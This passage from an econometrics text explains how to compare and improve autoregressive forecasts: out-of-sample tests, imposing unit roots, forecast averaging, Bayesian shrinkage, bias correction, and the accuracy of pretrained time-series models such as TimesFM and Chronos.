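This averages σ², the same as the small model's squared error. The forecaster then applies the usual one-sided normal test to the adjusted difference.

Clark and West expect the test to reject a correct small model slightly less often than its stated level. Later simulations in *A Comparison of Some Out-of-sample Tests of Predictability in Iterated Multi-step-ahead Forecasts* (2016) are consistent with this. The median rejection rate of a 10% test was 8.8% across 252 results covering nine forecast horizons.

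### Accuracy in the population and in the sample

The bootstrap and the Clark–West correction test whether two models would forecast equally well if the forecaster knew their true coefficients, which is called equal accuracy in the population. For nested models, this means testing whether the extra coefficients are zero. But a forecaster usually wants to know which model is more accurate in the sample, where the coefficients are estimated.

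A larger model that is better in the population can still forecast worse than a smaller one when its coefficients have to be estimated. With 100 observations, a second lag with a true partial autocorrelation of 0.05 is below the break-even value of 0.1, so estimating its coefficient makes the forecasts worse on average.

A significant Clark–West test is therefore not by itself a reason to use the larger model. The test adjusts for the error added by estimating the extra coefficients, but the larger model's forecasts would still contain that error.

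In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed a test that compares the forecast accuracy of two models in a finite sample. The forecaster estimates both models from a short rolling window of fixed length. The coefficient error does not shrink as the test includes more forecasts, so it remains part of the comparison. Normal critical values are valid even for nested models and for almost any estimation method. However, the result applies only to forecasts from a window of that length. Clark and McCracken note that no theory justifies the test for estimation samples that grow over time, although it behaves reasonably in their simulations.

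Two other papers deal directly with weak predictors. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) studies cases in which estimation error outweighs substantial predictive value, and derives tests that use the full sample instead of forecasts of past dates. *Nested forecast model comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2015) treats the larger model's extra coefficients as small but not zero, so that the two models are equally accurate in the sample. It develops a bootstrap for that case.

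Most of these tests assume stationary series. *Novel approach to predictive accuracy testing in nested environments* proposes a test for nested models that remains valid when the predictors are highly persistent.

### Imposing restrictions

Since tests rarely distinguish between good models, forecasters often rely on theory to reduce the coefficient term. Even eliminating the term would lower the RMSFE of the AR(4) model of US inflation by only 1.4%. The potential gain is greater with shorter samples and larger models.

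The simplest method is to fix a coefficient instead of estimating it. In a stationary series, fixing a coefficient at its true value saves about σ²/T. The cost of a wrong value does not depend on T. If a stationary AR(1) has a known mean of zero and the forecaster predicts no change, the error in the forecast is (1 − β₁)Y(T), which adds

(1 − β₁)²σ²/(1 − β₁²) = σ²(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)

Setting β₁ to 1 when its true value is lower increases the mean squared error of a one-step forecast. The increase is 0.5% of the shock variance σ² when β₁ is 0.99, 2.6% when it is 0.95 and 33% when it is 0.5. Estimating β₁ from 100 observations instead adds between 1% and 2% of σ², depending on how close the series is to a random walk. With that sample size, imposing a unit root therefore gives a more accurate forecast than estimating β₁ when the true value is 0.99, but a less accurate one when it is 0.95.

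The loss of accuracy grows with the horizon. In a second experiment, Lin and Wei use samples of 300 to 399 observations to forecast up to 60 periods ahead. The table gives the change in RMSFE from imposing a unit root.

| Largest root | 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3% | −2.3% | −2.7% |
| 0.99 | −0.1% | −0.3% | +10% |
| 0.95 | +0.9% | +9% | +46% |
| 0.5 | +5% | +41% | +55% |

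If a series has a unit root, not imposing it raises the root mean squared forecast error by less than 4% at any horizon, while imposing a unit root on a series without one can raise the error by half. For long forecasts, a forecaster who is unsure whether the root is 1 or 0.95 therefore risks a larger increase in error by imposing the unit root.

In the experiment, fitting four lags instead of the correct three raises the one-step RMSFE by only about 0.15%, close to the theoretical 0.14% for samples of this size. Fitting only two lags raises it by 3% when the largest root is 1, and by 0.7% when all the roots are 0.5.

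Lin and Wei's results for real data are mixed. They forecast six quarterly Taiwanese series, with only about 40 one-step forecasts for each. Imposing a unit root lowered the RMSFE for the exchange rate by 5% one quarter ahead and 30% twenty quarters ahead. For the money supply, it lowered the one-quarter RMSFE by 7% but more than doubled the twenty-quarter RMSFE.

### Averaging forecasts near a unit root

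A forecaster who doesn't know whether to impose a unit root can average the two forecasts. Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, derives a weight for a model with a linear trend. The restricted version sets two coefficients to zero, one on the lagged level of the series and one on the time trend. Let F measure how much worse it fits:

F = T × (restricted mean squared residual − unrestricted mean squared residual) / (unrestricted mean squared residual)

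If the unrestricted forecast gets weight w, the fit of the average is worse than the unrestricted fit by (1 − w)²F, in units of σ². Mallows's criterion, a relative of AIC, adds a penalty of 2 for each estimated coefficient. The two extra coefficients count only in proportion to their weight, so their penalty is 4w. Minimizing (1 − w)²F + 4w gives

w = 1 − 2/F

If F is 2 or less, the forecaster uses only the restricted forecast. With F = 4, the two forecasts get equal weight, and with F = 10, the unrestricted forecast gets 80% of the weight.

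In Hansen's large-sample calculations, the averaged forecast is more accurate than the unrestricted forecast at every distance from a unit root. Even when β₁ = 1 − 20/T, which is 0.8 for T = 100, its average squared distance from the oracle forecast within the sample is about 15% smaller than the unrestricted forecast's. A similar reduction for the next forecast would lower the total MSFE by less than 1%, because the coefficient term in this model is only about 5% of σ² when T = 100. If the series does have a unit root, imposing it is more accurate than averaging.

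Choosing one forecast with a unit-root test works much worse. The standard Dickey–Fuller test often fails to reject a unit root when the true coefficient is moderately below 1, so the forecaster wrongly imposes one. By Hansen's formula, with T = 100 and β₁ = 0.8, a forecast that imposes a unit root and estimates the drift has an average squared distance from the oracle forecast of 11% of σ². When the unit root is real, the distance is 1% of σ². Choosing by AIC avoids most of this risk, but it gives nearly the same results as always using the unrestricted forecast.

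Hansen's simulations with 50 and 200 observations closely match the large-sample results. When the number of lags is also unknown, the most accurate forecasts in every case come from averaging up to 26 models that differ in their number of lags and in whether they impose a unit root. These results cover only one-step forecasts. *Generalized forecast averaging in autoregressions with a near unit root* (Kejriwal and Yu, 2021) combines this averaging with feasible generalized least squares, a different way of estimating the trend.

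### Shrinkage and Bayesian priors

Averaging with a restricted forecast pulls the estimated coefficients part of the way towards chosen values. Shrinkage does this directly. For an AR(1) without an intercept, a Bayesian forecaster might start with the belief that β₁ is probably near zero, with a standard deviation of s. The estimate becomes

ΣY(t−1)Y(t) / [ΣY(t−1)² + σ²/s²]

The extra term in the denominator pulls the estimate towards zero, as if the forecaster had also seen 1/s² observations with lagged values of size σ and no persistence. With s = 0.2, the belief has the same effect as 25 such observations. The table gives approximate coefficient terms for T = 100.

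| True β₁ | Least squares | Prior centred on zero, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% of σ² | 0.6% of σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The prior lowers the coefficient term by more than a third if the series is unpredictable but raises it by half if β₁ = 0.5. A prior for a very persistent series should be centred nearer to 1. As the sample grows, the sum of squared lags becomes much larger than the extra term, so the estimate approaches the least-squares estimate.

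Forecasters use priors mostly in vector autoregressions, which have many coefficients. The best known is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman developed in the 1980s. Its standard deviation is smaller for more distant lags, which are assumed less likely to matter. In the version that Clark and McCracken use, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a variable's own first lag and 0.125 for its fourth. By the calculation above, these priors carry as much weight as 4 and 64 observations, so with 80 real observations, the prior would hardly change the first coefficient but would shrink the fourth by nearly half. Clark and McCracken cite several studies in which Bayesian vector autoregressions forecast better than least squares, with larger gains in larger models, and one in which least squares did better.

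### Correcting the bias

In an AR(1) with an intercept, least squares underestimates β₁ by about (1 + 3β₁)/T on average. A simple correction adds (1 + 3b₁)/T to the estimate b₁. This removes most of the average error but multiplies the random error by 1 + 3/T, so the variance rises by about 6/T, or 12% when T = 50.

When β₁ = 0.5 and T = 50, the slope estimate has a bias of −0.05 and a variance of about 0.015. Correcting the bias lowers the slope's mean squared error from 0.0175 to about 0.0169, which reduces the MSFE by less than 0.1%. When β₁ = 0, the bias is so small that the correction raises the slope's mean squared error by about 10%.

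The correction looks more useful for persistent series, where the bias is larger, but it can turn a stationary estimate into an explosive one. With T = 50, any estimate above about 0.92 becomes greater than 1 after correction. An explosive estimate hardly matters one step ahead, but the error it causes grows quickly at longer horizons. A forecaster would therefore need to cap the corrected estimate, usually at or just below 1.

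### Estimators suited to the shocks

Other methods can estimate some autoregressions more precisely than least squares. In Ing and Yang's models with positive shocks, for example, the smallest ratio of any value to the one before it is an estimate of β₁. When T = 100 and the shocks are exponential, using this estimate instead of least squares lowers the mean squared forecast error by 1% of σ² for a stationary series and 3% for a random walk.

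Suppose the density of the shocks near zero is proportional to x^(α−1), so a larger α makes tiny shocks rarer. Exponential shocks have α = 1. The smallest ratio is better than least squares if α is below 2. It is worse if α is above 2, where part of its coefficient term shrinks only like 1/T^(2/α). For a random walk with gamma-distributed shocks, α = 4 and 1,000 observations, Ing and Yang's large-sample formula gives a coefficient term of 2% of σ², compared with 0.4% for least squares.

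Since α is hard to estimate, Ing and Yang recommend choosing the method with the smaller accumulated squared forecast error. They prove that if one method is better, this choice is almost always correct in large samples. In their simulations, when the methods differed clearly and their early errors were well behaved, the choice was correct for 76% to 92% of stationary series with 200 observations and more than 93% of those with 2,000.

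In harder cases, a few large early errors dominated the totals. For one such process, the procedure chose correctly only 30% of the time with 2,000 observations. Starting the totals at observation 200 instead of 20 raised this to 70%.

Ing and Yang also apply the procedure to truck defects, a blowfly population and the Pennsylvania cancer death rates. In all three series, the method with the lower accumulated error did better on the last tenth of the data, but each series had only five to nine test forecasts.

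### Pretrained forecasting models

A forecaster can avoid fitting coefficients to each series by using a pretrained forecasting model, also called a time-series foundation model, such as Google's TimesFM or Amazon's Chronos. Developers train a large neural network on many other series, and the forecaster then gives it the recent values of a new series.

The forecast error still has two parts. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, show that for any forecast made only from past information,

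MSFE = σ² + Q

Q is the average squared difference between the forecast and the best possible forecast from the same information. The cross term is zero for the same reason as in an autoregression.

For an autoregression, Q is the coefficient term plus any approximation error. For a pretrained model, Q depends on how well the patterns in the training data match the new series. The pretrained model is more accurate than an AR(4) if its Q is lower. By the k/T rule, the AR(4)'s Q is at least 21% of σ² with T = 24, 2.9% with T = 172 and 0.5% with T = 1,000. Pretrained models therefore have the most room to improve on autoregressions in short series. In a long, stable series that follows a simple autoregression, they can reduce the error by a fraction of a percent at best.

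The split fails if the training data include the test dates, which is another form of look-ahead bias. A fair comparison therefore needs test data from after training ends.

When Wan and colleagues gave TimesFM and Chronos hourly returns on 1,000 US stocks, the forecasts stayed close to zero. Forecasts this flat can still be good. When a forecast has the scale that minimizes squared error, the ratio of its standard deviation to that of the outcomes equals its correlation with them. So for an AR(1), the oracle forecast's standard deviation is |β₁| times that of the series. With the estimated coefficient of −0.238 for changes in US inflation, the forecasts would vary about a quarter as much as the outcomes.

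The two pretrained models follow this pattern across 97 test settings from a public benchmark. Wan and colleagues measured how predictable each data set was by fitting simpler models. Where the simpler models explained at least 30% of the variation, the pretrained forecasts varied about three-quarters as much as the outcomes. Where they explained less than 5%, the pretrained forecasts varied less than 6% as much as the outcomes. The pretrained models therefore make smaller predictions when there is less to predict, but this does not show that Q is small.

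A flat forecast can also miss predictable movements. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues trained a small neural network on the stock returns to minimize squared error, and its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.046 with the returns across stocks. When they trained the same network to maximize that correlation, it reached 0.124. Judging by the squares of these correlations, the first version explained about 0.2% of the variation when at least 1.5% was predictable. But the second version's predictions were 25 times as spread out as the actual returns, and its mean squared error was about 1,000 times higher.

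Comparisons with autoregressions are still limited. In Wan and colleagues' tests, DLinear had a slightly lower mean squared error on stock returns than the small neural network. DLinear closely resembles an autoregression, since it forecasts from a linear combination of the last 96 hourly values, but neither it nor the neural network was pretrained. Wan and colleagues also cite a large 2025 evaluation by Rahimikia and colleagues, in which pretrained models forecast stock returns poorly even after further training on returns. Pretrained models did better in tests by Ebrahim and colleagues, at least on series with a sudden jump in level.

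Average errors across many series can be misleading in such tests. Wan and colleagues show that if σ² varies much more between series than Q does, ranking the series by mean squared error ranks them almost entirely by noise. If a pretrained model has a low error on one data set and an autoregression has a high error on another, the difference may therefore reflect only the size of the shocks. A fair comparison requires both methods to forecast the same series on the same dates.
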